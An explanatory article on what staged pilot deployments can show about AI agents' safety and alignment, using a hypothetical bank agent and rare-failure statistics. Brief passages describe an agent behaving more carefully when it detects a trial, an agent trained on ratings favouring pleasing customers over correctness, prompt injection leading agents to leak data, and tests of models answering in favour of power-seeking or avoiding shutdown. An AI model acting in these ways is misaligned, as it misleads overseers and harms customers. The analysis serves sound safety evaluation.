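# Staged pilot deployments as evidence about the safety and alignment of AI systems

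## What a staged pilot is and what it is supposed to show

A pilot deployment is a real but limited use of an AI system, before its owner decides whether to expand it. The use may be limited by place (a few branches of a bank, one ward of a hospital), people (employees before customers), task (questions about opening hours before questions about loans) or time. The wider use that follows, up to full scale, is the rollout. In a staged deployment, the owner expands use in planned steps, and each step depends on what the previous one showed. A gate is a condition, set in advance, that the system must meet before the next step begins. A rollback is a return to the earlier system, or to human work, after a problem appears.

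Staged deployment is much older than AI. Drug companies give a new compound to a few dozen volunteers before they give it to thousands of patients, and engineers have long tried new software on a few machines first. The practice relies on inferring that a system will behave well everywhere because it behaved well where its owner tried it. Whether that follows depends on many things that the pilot itself may not reveal.

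A hypothetical bank has built a customer-service agent on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The agent can look up accounts, block lost cards and refund small fees. In a 40-day pilot with customers of five branches, it handles 20,000 conversations without a serious failure. The bank defines a serious failure as giving account details to the wrong person, moving money without authority, or giving advice that costs a customer a substantial sum. The head of customer service now proposes to use the agent throughout the bank, for 10 million conversations a year. That is about 27,400 a day, compared with 500 in the pilot, so the rollout would pass the pilot's total on its first day.

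Real organisations often face such proposals. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found that 51% of large US banks were piloting AI agents in spring 2026 and another 39% had already deployed them. Worldwide, 29% of financial firms were piloting agents and 23% were past that stage, according to the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, McKinsey surveyed US health care leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology firms and other organisations, and found that 51% were pursuing trial projects with agents and 19% had implemented them. UPMC Enterprises (2026) found that 92% of health systems evaluate outside AI tools before deployment, using methods that range from formal testing protocols to limited pilots.

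*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems with persistent objectives that plan over several steps and act on the outside world through software tools. A chat model only returns text, and a decision aid, such as a program that flags patients at risk of sepsis, only advises a person who then decides. The same flaw can do far more harm in an agent. When an attacker hides instructions in text that the system reads (a prompt injection), a chat model may write something misleading, while an agent may run unauthorised code or send out private data.

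Most agents now used in finance mainly advise. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, of 105 UK firms the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority questioned in detail, 80% had deployed agents but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. About 16% used agents for automated customer communications, and at most 9% used them, or planned to within a year, for sensitive steps such as initiating payments. The invented bank is therefore only slightly ahead of the field. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Morgan Stanley would begin testing assistants that deal with clients around the clock.

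### How a pilot differs from other trials

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) places a pilot after simulation and testing in an isolated copy of the working environment, and before full deployment with monitoring. The pilot differs from the other stages because it puts the system into real use at limited scale, with extra safety controls and closer human oversight. Software engineers and medical researchers have several other ways of trying out a system that people sometimes also call pilots. These methods differ in who sees the output and whether the system can act, and therefore in what people can learn from them.

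| Kind of trial | Who sees the output | Can the system act? | What people can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory evaluation | Testers and graders | Only in a simulated or isolated environment | Abilities and faults on chosen cases, including staged attacks |
| Shadow mode | Researchers, usually afterwards; nobody who handles the case | No | Accuracy on live cases, but not how people respond |
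| Canary release | A small share of ordinary users, who usually do not know | Yes | Whether a new version breaks something common or obvious |
| A/B test | Users, split at random between two versions | Yes | Which version does better on average on a chosen measure |
| Randomised trial | Those whom chance has assigned to the AI, or the staff who serve them | Yes, or it advises someone who does | The effect on an important outcome, compared with usual practice |
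| Pilot | Staff and users at selected sites | Yes, within limits | How the system works in real use, at those sites and under those limits |

A laboratory evaluation uses cases that testers have written or collected. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, recommend that it include complete runs in a staging environment, a close copy of the live system where testers can check which files the agent wrote and which records it changed. Testers can repeat a case many times, which matters because a language model may answer the same question differently on each run. They can also stage attacks that a bank would not allow against its real customers. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer such adversarial tests to long runs under normal conditions. In this one respect the laboratory has an advantage over a pilot, which runs mostly under normal conditions.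 But testers find only what they think to look for. Huo and colleagues report that only 7 to 8% of the tests in open-source agent projects address matters such as security, privacy and resilience, and that the field has no accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough.

In shadow mode, which medical researchers call a silent trial, the system works on live cases but its output is withheld and has no effect. This is nearly ideal for a decision aid. The program reads the day's scans, radiologists report on them as usual, and researchers later compare the two. Shadow mode suits a conversational agent less well. Suppose the bank's agent drafts a reply in the background while an employee sends a different one. The customer then answers the employee, and the conversation may go differently than it would have if the agent's reply had been sent. Shadow mode can therefore test the agent's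 replies individually, but it cannot show how a conversation would develop if the agent were conducting it.

A canary release sends a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, to a new version and the rest to the old one. The new version is fully live for the users it reaches. Engineers watch error rates and complaints for some hours or days, and switch back if the figures worsen. A pilot is supposed to inform the decision to expand, whereas a canary release usually comes after that decision, as a careful way of carrying it out.

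An A/B test also divides traffic, but it does so at random to compare the results. If half of the bank's customers get the agent and half get the old menu system, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the bank can attribute a difference in the share of problems solved to the agent. An A/B test is technically a randomised trial, though on a website it may last only a week and count clicks. In medicine, "randomised trial" also implies that researchers decide beforehand what to measure and how to analyse it, compare the AI with usual care, and follow people long enough to see what happens to them.

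In a pilot, unlike in the laboratory or in shadow mode, the agent's actions have real effects and people respond to them. Customers rephrase their questions or give up, employees come to trust the agent or learn to work around it, and a card the agent blocks stays blocked. But a pilot usually lacks a comparison. The bank knows that its agent had no serious failures in 20,000 conversations, but not how many its human staff would have had with the same customers. The bank could choose its pilot branches at random and keep others as a control group, which would make its pilot a randomised trial as well.

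### Limiting damage and producing evidence

People run pilots partly to limit damage while they are still learning. With the agent in five branches, a fault touches at most a few hundred conversations a day, and the bank can withdraw it the same day. Reid and colleagues give this as a reason for increasing exposure step by step, since failures then come to light while their consequences are contained and reversible. People also run pilots to produce evidence for expansion. For this purpose, Reid and colleagues want each stage to test what the earlier ones suggested, and they treat any discrepancy as a reason to investigate before going further.

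Safeguards that limit damage during a pilot can also weaken the evidence it produces. Suppose employees read each of the agent's replies and correct the bad ones before the customer sees them. This protects customers well, but the clean record then reflects the work of both the agent and the employees. If one person can check 100 conversations a day, five people are enough for the pilot, while the rollout would need about 274. Unless the bank plans to employ that many reviewers, it has tested an arrangement that it won't use in the rollout. Reid and colleagues similarly caution that, in groups of cooperating agents, close oversight during a pilot may mask faults that emerge once people reduce their oversight.

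The bank could recover some of the lost evidence by keeping the agent's original drafts and counting the errors that employees caught. The protected pilot would then include something close to shadow mode. The bank could also follow Huo and colleagues, who advise organisations to settle which of an agent's decisions a person reviews before they take effect, which afterwards and which not at all. A pilot that uses the rollout's settings from the start gives better evidence but exposes its customers to more risk, and no design avoids that trade-off entirely.

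A pilot's small scale limits the damage only if the agent's permissions are equally limited. An agent that serves five branches but can read the whole customer database could leak the records of people who have never spoken to it.

Evidence from pilots matters because managers expect to expand them. In Deloitte's survey, 24% of financial-services organisations had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production, and 53% expected to reach that level within three to six months. That schedule leaves little time to find out whether a pilot ran without incident because the system behaves well or only because the pilot was closely guarded.

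### Safety and alignment

A system is safe in a given use if it leads to few harmful outcomes there. It is aligned if it pursues what its users and developers intend. The two often go together, but a system can have either without the other. The bank's agent might be aligned, in that it is trying, so far as the word applies, to do what the customer wants, but still misread a name and block the wrong person's card, which is a safety failure. Or it might be misaligned because its training rewarded high customer ratings and led it to favour pleasing the customer over being correct. As long as an employee must approve every refund, this misalignment may harm nobody, and the pilot will then record no harmful outcomes.

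The literature on deployment tends to concentrate on the first kind of problem. Reid and colleagues put unreliability ahead of strategic deception because, they argue, most risks to organisations in mid-2025 came from models' limited capabilities rather than from skilled manipulation, though they also advise practitioners to keep following research on deception. Qi and colleagues likewise focus on safety and security and treat value alignment as context. This focus is reasonable for a decision aid such as a program that scores sepsis risk, where the alignment question is only whether its developers trained it to predict the right quantity. The question is broader for an agent that can choose among actions.

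A pilot gives fairly direct evidence about safety, at least in the conditions where it ran, because it records outcomes. Its evidence about alignment is indirect, because good conduct supports alignment only to the extent that a misaligned system would have behaved worse in the same circumstances. If an agent that aims at good ratings and an agent that aims at correct answers would both get through the 40 days without a serious failure, a clean record should leave the bank's view of the system's alignment roughly unchanged.

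### The argument for expansion

The case for the rollout starts from an observation, that the system behaved well in the pilot. To get from there to the conclusion takes six premises, which proposals for expansion seldom spell out:

1. The pilot was large enough to show the failures that matter.
2. Its cases resemble those of the rollout.
3. Its sites and users are typical.
4. Its measures would register the harm.
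5. The system, its supervision and its surroundings stay the same.
6. The system behaves the same on trial as in full use.

Therefore the rollout will be acceptably safe.

Each of these claims could be false for the bank even if the others are true. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear among 20,000, but would occur about 100 times a year in the rollout. The 40 days may have missed the weeks when customers ask about tax. The five branches may have volunteered, and so may not be typical. The bank may count complaints, and so miss customers who followed bad advice and never found out. After the pilot, the developers may reword the agent's instructions or connect it to another tool, and Reid and colleagues warn that such a change in effect makes it a different agent from the one tested. Finally, the agent may behave more carefully when something in its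 input indicates a trial, which most other things that people pilot cannot do. A new drug may disappoint because its trial was too small or the patients were unusual, but it does not detect the trial and act differently.

Reid and colleagues treat several of these worries as questions of validity, meaning whether an assessment measures what it should and supports the decision based on it. They write mainly about simulations, and suggest a rough correction in which the failure rate (the probability that a single case ends in the harm) is multiplied by a safety factor that is larger the less one trusts the simulation. For a pilot, the correction has to start from the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible. It can't start from the observed rate, because the bank observed no failures and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

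The argument needs all six premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If the bank were 90% confident of each premise, and the six were independent, it could be only 53% confident that all of them hold (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). This figure is a rough guide, because the premises are not independent. Branches that volunteer, for example, probably have unusual customers and cases as well. If a premise is false, the pilot has not shown that the rollout is safe. The rollout may still be safe, and the bank may have other reasons to think so.

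A pilot also cannot determine what "acceptably" means in the conclusion. At one serious failure per million conversations, the bank would have ten a year. Whether ten is tolerable depends on what the failures are, how many the bank's human staff cause now, and who is harmed. Someone has to decide this before the pilot begins if the result is to count as evidence for or against the conclusion.

A defender of the proposal might argue that the bank can expand before establishing all six premises, because it can monitor the agent and roll back at the first sign of trouble. This works for errors the bank can find and correct quickly, such as a wrongly refunded fee, which shows up in the accounts within days. But bad pension advice can look sound for years. By the time anyone noticed the error, the agent would have repeated it to many people, and withdrawing the agent would not give them their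 money back.

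## How much a pilot without failures proves about rare failures

The bank's agent handled 20,000 pilot conversations without a serious failure. Suppose the pilot was ideal in every respect but size: the rollout will bring the same kinds of customers, the bank would have noticed any serious failure, and nobody will change the agent afterwards. The only premise left to test is then the first of the six behind the case for expansion, that the pilot was large enough to show the failures that matter. We can test this premise more directly with arithmetic than we can the others.

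### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's failure rate per conversation. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p. If conversations are independent of one another, n of them all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

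For the bank, the upper bound is 3/20,000, or 0.00015, which is one serious failure in about 6,700 conversations. At 10 million conversations a year, that rate would produce 1,500 serious failures, about four a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the pilot cannot rule out a rate this high at the usual standard of evidence.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean pilot | Expected failures in a year of the rollout |
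|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,700 | 5% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 37% | 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 98% | 10 |

The lower rows matter most to the decision. An agent that would cause ten serious failures a year has a 98% chance of a clean pilot, and one that would cause 100 still has an 82% chance. A clean pilot therefore favours the better agent by a factor of only 1.2, which hardly helps the bank tell which one it has. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem for language models in general, which people use so widely that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

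To show with 95% confidence that the agent fails at most once in a million conversations, the bank would need 3 million conversations without a failure. If one failure occurred, it would need about 4.7 million. At the pilot's pace of 500 a day, 3 million conversations would take more than 16 years. At the rollout's pace they would take 110 days, but the test would then involve the whole customer base.

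The bound is also weaker for any smaller group of cases. If 200 of the pilot's conversations were about pensions, the 95% bound for pension conversations is 3/200, or 1.5%. So even after 20,000 conversations without a failure, the bank may know little about the failure rate in those where bad advice would cost a customer most.

### When cases are not independent

The rule of three assumes that conversations are independent, but conversations at one branch tend to resemble each other. Customers may share an employer, a pension scheme or a first language, and some come back several times with the same problem. If the agent mishandles a pension scheme that nobody at the five branches belongs to, another 20,000 conversations there would not reveal the error.

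Survey statisticians describe this resemblance with an intra-cluster correlation, here an intra-branch correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the outcomes of two conversations at the same branch are no more alike than those of two conversations at different branches, and 1 if all conversations at a branch end the same way. With m conversations per branch, the correlation multiplies the variance of an estimated average by the design effect:

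1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For 4,000 conversations per branch and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 3,999 × 0.01, or about 41. The effective sample is therefore 20,000 / 41, or about 490 conversations. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 0.6%, which would allow about 61,000 serious failures a year instead of 1,500.

This approximation is crude for rare failures. The design effect describes how correlation widens the uncertainty of an average, which differs somewhat from how it changes the chance of seeing no failures. A correlation of 0.01 is also large for a rare event. If the average failure rate were 1 in 10,000, that correlation would mean the rates of individual branches had a standard deviation of ten times the average, with nearly all the failures in a few branches. If the bank assumes that branch rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions, the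 same correlation gives a bound of about 0.16%, or 16,000 failures a year. That is much lower than 61,000 but still about eleven times the bound from the rule of three.

The bank cannot estimate the correlation of serious failures from a pilot that had none. It could look at how smaller errors cluster and assume that serious ones cluster similarly, though they may not. Spreading the pilot across more branches would help. With the same 20,000 conversations at 100 branches and the same correlation, the design effect would be about 3.

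Researchers who test agents in the laboratory also have to account for clustering. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a user's digital workspace, derives its cases from 76 source tasks. It calculates 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, keeping all the cases from each task together, so that variations on one task are not treated as independent tests.

### From a bound to a probability

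A 95% confidence bound does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.00015. To get a probability, the bank has to start from a prior, a distribution that describes how likely it thought each failure rate was before the pilot, and update it with Bayes' theorem. A uniform prior treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean conversations, the probability that the next N are all clean is then

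∫(1 − p)^(n+N) dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With n = 20,000 and N = 10 million, the result is about 0.2%. Even the rollout's first day, with its 27,400 conversations, would have only a 42% chance of passing without a serious failure.

Nobody at the bank would hold a uniform prior, because it implies that they expected the agent to fail seriously in half of its conversations, and they would not have let such an agent talk to customers. The bank can express greater confidence by acting as if it had seen c clean conversations before the pilot, which changes the formula to (n + c + 1)/(n + c + N + 1). For an even chance of a year without serious failures, c has to be almost 10 million. About 0.2% of the clean conversations in the calculation would then come from the pilot, and the rest would be assumed in the prior.

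A prior that strong needs a justification from outside the pilot. The best justification would be a long record of nearly the same agent doing nearly the same work at other banks. The agent's design could also provide one. Suppose ordinary software, separate from the language model, blocks access to any account until the customer has passed an identity check, and blocks refunds above a fixed limit. Engineers can test simple checks like these far more thoroughly than they can test the model, so the bank may have good reason to think certain failures are nearly impossible. But no such check exists for bad advice, so the bank should not extend its confidence about account access to the agent's advice.

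### Limits found for aircraft and driverless cars

Reliability engineers faced the same problem with civil aircraft, whose critical systems were required to fail catastrophically less than once in 10^9 hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that, for an observer with almost no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, just as the bank's agent has an even chance, under the uniform prior, of getting through another 20,000 conversations. To expect a median of 10^9 hours before the next failure, the observer would first have to see 10^9 hours of operation without failure, or about 114,000 years. An observer who can test for only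 1,000 hours can arrive at a median of a million hours only by essentially believing in that figure before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini then looked for evidence that could support such a belief, and found each kind insufficient. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer who knows nothing else should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next, so ten successes out of ten justify only 92%. Versions of a program written by separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because the same inputs are hard for all of them. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in use. Combining these kinds of evidence justified more confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

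Fixing faults as they appear also improves reliability only slowly. In test data from a command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, then wait longer and longer for the rest. If the bank finds and repairs several faults during a pilot, it will have a better agent, but the remaining faults will be harder to find.

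*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

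These results limit what people can learn from a given amount of testing before release, and the amount of testing has grown. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and its sister company Waymo had passed 20 million by 2020. But *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the reliability of machine-learning components, still assumes that mileage alone is not a practical way to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes.

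In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and objected to readers who had attributed a fixed numerical limit to them. They wrote that what people can establish depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts shifted from the length of the test to whether the simulation and its automatic judging of results could be trusted. The bank could likewise have one language model play 10 million customers and another grade the replies. This would produce plenty of conversations, but the bank would need to know how often the grader misses a serious failure.

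### Conservative Bayesian inference

To specify a full prior distribution, the bank must put a probability on every possible failure rate, and few people can defend those probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its engineering target". The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that belief leads to the least favourable conclusion.

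Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to the 275 million miles. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 10% confident beforehand needs 476 million. The method can therefore require fewer or more miles than the classical calculation, and it shows how much the conclusion depends on prior belief.

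The same formula applies to the bank. Suppose the separate identity check and refund limit make the bank 90% confident that its agent fails at most once in 100 million conversations, and it wants to be 95% confident that the agent fails at most once in a million. It then needs about 750,000 conversations without a failure instead of 3 million. The 20,000 it has would raise its confidence in the one-in-a-million limit only from 90% to 90.2%.

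Failures greatly increase the mileage this method requires. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculated that the cars would need about 79 billion miles to support a claim that requires 5 billion under the classical method. Changes to the system can also require much more driving. Suppose that the cars have driven the required 69 million miles and the developer then updates their software. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no less safe can accept it without further driving. An assessor who is 99% confident of this needs another 19 million miles without a failure, and one who is 80% confident needs another 170 million.

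*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates the probability of getting through a limited future period without an accident, rather than the failure rate. In the basic version, the assessor states only the prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults. The worst-case answer then depends on that probability and on the ratio of future to past operation. If the bank gave its agent a 90% probability of having no such faults, the clean pilot would justify 94% confidence that the next 100,000 conversations, five times as many as in the pilot, would pass without an accident. Those conversations would take 200 days at the pilot's pace but less than four at the rollout's. For the whole first year, which is 500 times the size of the pilot, the figure is 90.1%, so the pilot would have added almost nothing to the bank's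 initial confidence. Bishop and colleagues propose using the method to pace an expansion, which it suits better than approving the whole expansion at once.

A 90% probability that a language model has no dangerous faults seems hard to justify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects that assumption even for driverless cars, because they rely on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task. Bishop and colleagues allow for systems with a small failure rate, but their simple formula then holds only approximately and for a short early period. They also give reasons to be wary of prior confidence in general. Expert teams developed and checked the early Space Shuttle software and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system at great expense. Yet the Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the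 Ariane system was certain to destroy the rocket. Conservative inference guards against hidden assumptions in a prior, but it cannot correct a stated belief that is wrong. At the bank, the people asked to state that belief may be the same people who want the rollout.

Later work relaxed other assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds for tests whose outcomes may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that count failures without distinguishing their kinds, such as a car's safety monitor stepping in needlessly and failing to step in when it should have. They found that assessors who try to use such records cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.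 If a longer pilot at the bank produced a few serious failures, a log that recorded only their number would have the same weakness.

### Forecasting from near misses

All of these calculations count a conversation as either a success or a failure, which ignores that some successes were probably closer to failure than others. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a customer who received a good answer might have received a harmful one to the same question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, presents a way to use these near misses.

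The first step is to estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that query. The most direct way is to submit the same query many times and count how often the behaviour appears. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 500 attempts would almost certainly pass if tested once, but repeated testing can show that it is riskier than a query that never produces one.

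Next, they convert each elicitation probability p into an elicitation score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p, from about −2.6 for one in a million to −1.5 for one in a hundred and 0.4 for one half. They use this scale because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel form, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises.

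They fit this line by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set, and extend it to volumes they have not tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank tests 1,000 customer messages, and that the line passes through a score of −2 for the top 1 in 100 messages and −1.5 for the top 1 in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in volume then adds 0.5 to the score, so the top 1 in 100,000 would have a score of −0.5. Converted back to probabilities, these scores mean that the worst message in 1,000 leads to a failure about 1% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 19%. The bank could also use the line to estimate the probability of at least one failure across all the messages, which is closer to what it wants to know.

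Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they encourage a developer to release a model that is riskier than it looks.

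The average error was less reassuring, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since nearly three quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of these misses were on very small probabilities, and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. But very small probabilities matter to a bank with 10 million conversations a year.

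In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model many different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt it to a task, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. Where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, the error was 0.14. This experiment is more about alignment than accidents, though they caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended use.

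The bank would face practical obstacles. To replay each pilot message 100 times, it would need 2 million outputs and a reliable way to grade them, although it could stop early on messages that look harmless. It would also need at least ten messages with an elicitation probability above zero, because the score cannot be calculated for a probability of zero. If the failure is so rare that it never appears in the replays, the bank would have no points to fit the line to. These experiments also tested single answers, whereas a failure by the bank's agent may develop over several turns and involve actions in an account.

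Several papers propose ways to make such forecasts more efficient or precise. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query, then uses extreme value theory to predict the worst risk among new queries. Its test used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased queries to predict the other 70%, a far shorter extrapolation than the bank's factor of 500. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers precise estimates of individual rare events, which could improve the inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train agents so that their worst cases are easier to predict from a small set of tasks, though the agents may not fail less often.

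In deployment simulation, a developer replays past user conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how it will behave after release. OpenAI's version cannot reliably measure how often very rare behaviour occurs, for the same reason that the bank's pilot cannot. Deliberate searches for harmful prompts find rare failures but do not measure how often ordinary use would cause them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes a method for estimating the probability of severe behaviour under a stated distribution of prompts, using only the model's inputs and outputs.

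Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They suggest that developers could meet this condition by drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test, but acknowledge that people may use a model in new ways and that attackers adapt to it. The bank's forecast would apply only to customers like those of the five branches over the 40 days, however far the bank extended the line through the ten riskiest messages.

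## When the rollout brings different cases from the pilot

The second premise of the argument for expansion is that the rollout's cases will resemble the pilot's. They almost certainly won't match exactly, because five branches over 40 days cannot reproduce the full range of cases the whole bank handles in a year. The bank therefore needs to know how the cases will differ and how much of its evidence will still apply.

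### How the cases can change

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, a paper on medical measurements, describes dataset shift as a mismatch between the individuals from whom researchers estimate a statistical link and the population that should benefit from it. The same idea carries over to conversations. Let x be a case, meaning everything the agent has to go on: the customer's words, the account, the date. Let y be the right response to it. In the pilot, cases and right responses occur together with probability P(x, y), and in the rollout with probability Q(x, y). Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. Each distribution splits into two factors:

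P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each case comes up, and P(y | x) describes which response is right once the case is known.

If only P(x) changes, the bank gets a different mix of cases. This is called covariate shift. For example, branches in farming country get more questions about seasonal loans, and the end of the tax year brings questions about allowances. The agent handles each kind of request as well as it did in the pilot, but it may get hard ones more often.

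Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same case has a new right answer. In March the agent correctly tells a customer that card payments abroad are free. In April the bank introduces a fee, and the same reply is now wrong. Analysis of the pilot's conversations could not reveal this change, because they contain only the old answer.

An agent's own actions can also change the cases it receives, so Q depends partly on the agent. If it refunds small fees readily, more customers will ask for refunds, some of them dishonestly. If it gives a muddled answer, the customer comes back with a harder question and a half-corrected account. Chat models and decision aids have this effect too, but mainly through the people who act on their output. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) treats the effect as a major concern for chat models, since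 any release changes what users type, especially when they adapt to what the new model can do.

### Estimating the rollout's failure rate from the pilot

The pilot had no serious failures, so a worked example has to use smaller ones. Suppose the bank counts as an error any reply that an employee later has to correct. The agent makes an error in 0.1% of routine requests and 2% of complex ones. In the pilot, 90% of requests were routine and 10% complex, so the overall rate was

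0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

That is 58 errors in 20,000 conversations, 18 of them in routine requests and 40 in complex ones. Across the whole bank, only 60% of requests are routine:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%

The bank planned for 29,000 errors a year and will get 86,000, though the system has not changed. A manager who watches only the overall error rate will conclude that the agent has got worse and may ask the developers to fix a fault that doesn't exist. If the rollout had brought simpler requests, the same manager would have wrongly concluded that the agent had improved.

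When the bank knows the new mix, it can correct for it by reweighting. Let f(k) be the failure rate for requests of kind k. The rollout's failure rate is then

R = Σ Q(k) × f(k) = Σ P(k) × [Q(k) / P(k)] × f(k)

where the sums run over all kinds of request. The ratio Q(k) / P(k) is a weight that expresses how much commoner a kind of request is in the rollout than it was in the pilot. For routine requests it is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and for complex ones it is 0.4 / 0.1, or 4. The 18 routine errors therefore count as 12 and the 40 complex errors as 160. Dividing the total of 172 by 20,000 gives 0.86%, the right answer, from pilot data alone plus knowledge of the new mix. The bank could get that knowledge from records of what customers ask at its other branches.

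The correction makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, commonly measured as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 10,000 here, half the number of conversations the bank observed. The correction also assumes that f(k) stays the same, which would be false under concept shift. The categories have to be fine enough, too. "Complex" might cover both a disputed payment and a divorce that splits a joint account. If the agent handles the first well and the second badly, and the rollout brings more divorces, 2% is no longer the right rate for complex requests.

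The pilot had no serious failures, so reweighting cannot estimate their rate, but it does raise the upper bound. In the worst case that a clean pilot leaves plausible, all serious failures would be among complex requests. The pilot had only 2,000 of these, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 / 2,000, or 0.15%, on their failure rate. Because complex requests make up 40% of the rollout, the overall rate could be as high as 0.06%, or 6,000 serious failures a year, compared with a bound of 1,500 if the mix were unchanged.

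The formula doesn't work for kinds of request that the pilot never contained. Suppose that 1% of the rollout's conversations concern the accounts of customers who have died, and that no such conversation took place at the five branches. P(k) is then zero, so calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and f(k) could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the other requests keep their 60/40 mix, the bank can say only that the overall error rate will lie between 0.85% and 1.85%. More conversations at the same branches would narrow that range only if at least one of them concerned a death. The bank could argue that bereavement cases resemble other complex requests, and it may be right, but its conclusion would then rest on that argument rather than on evidence from the pilot.

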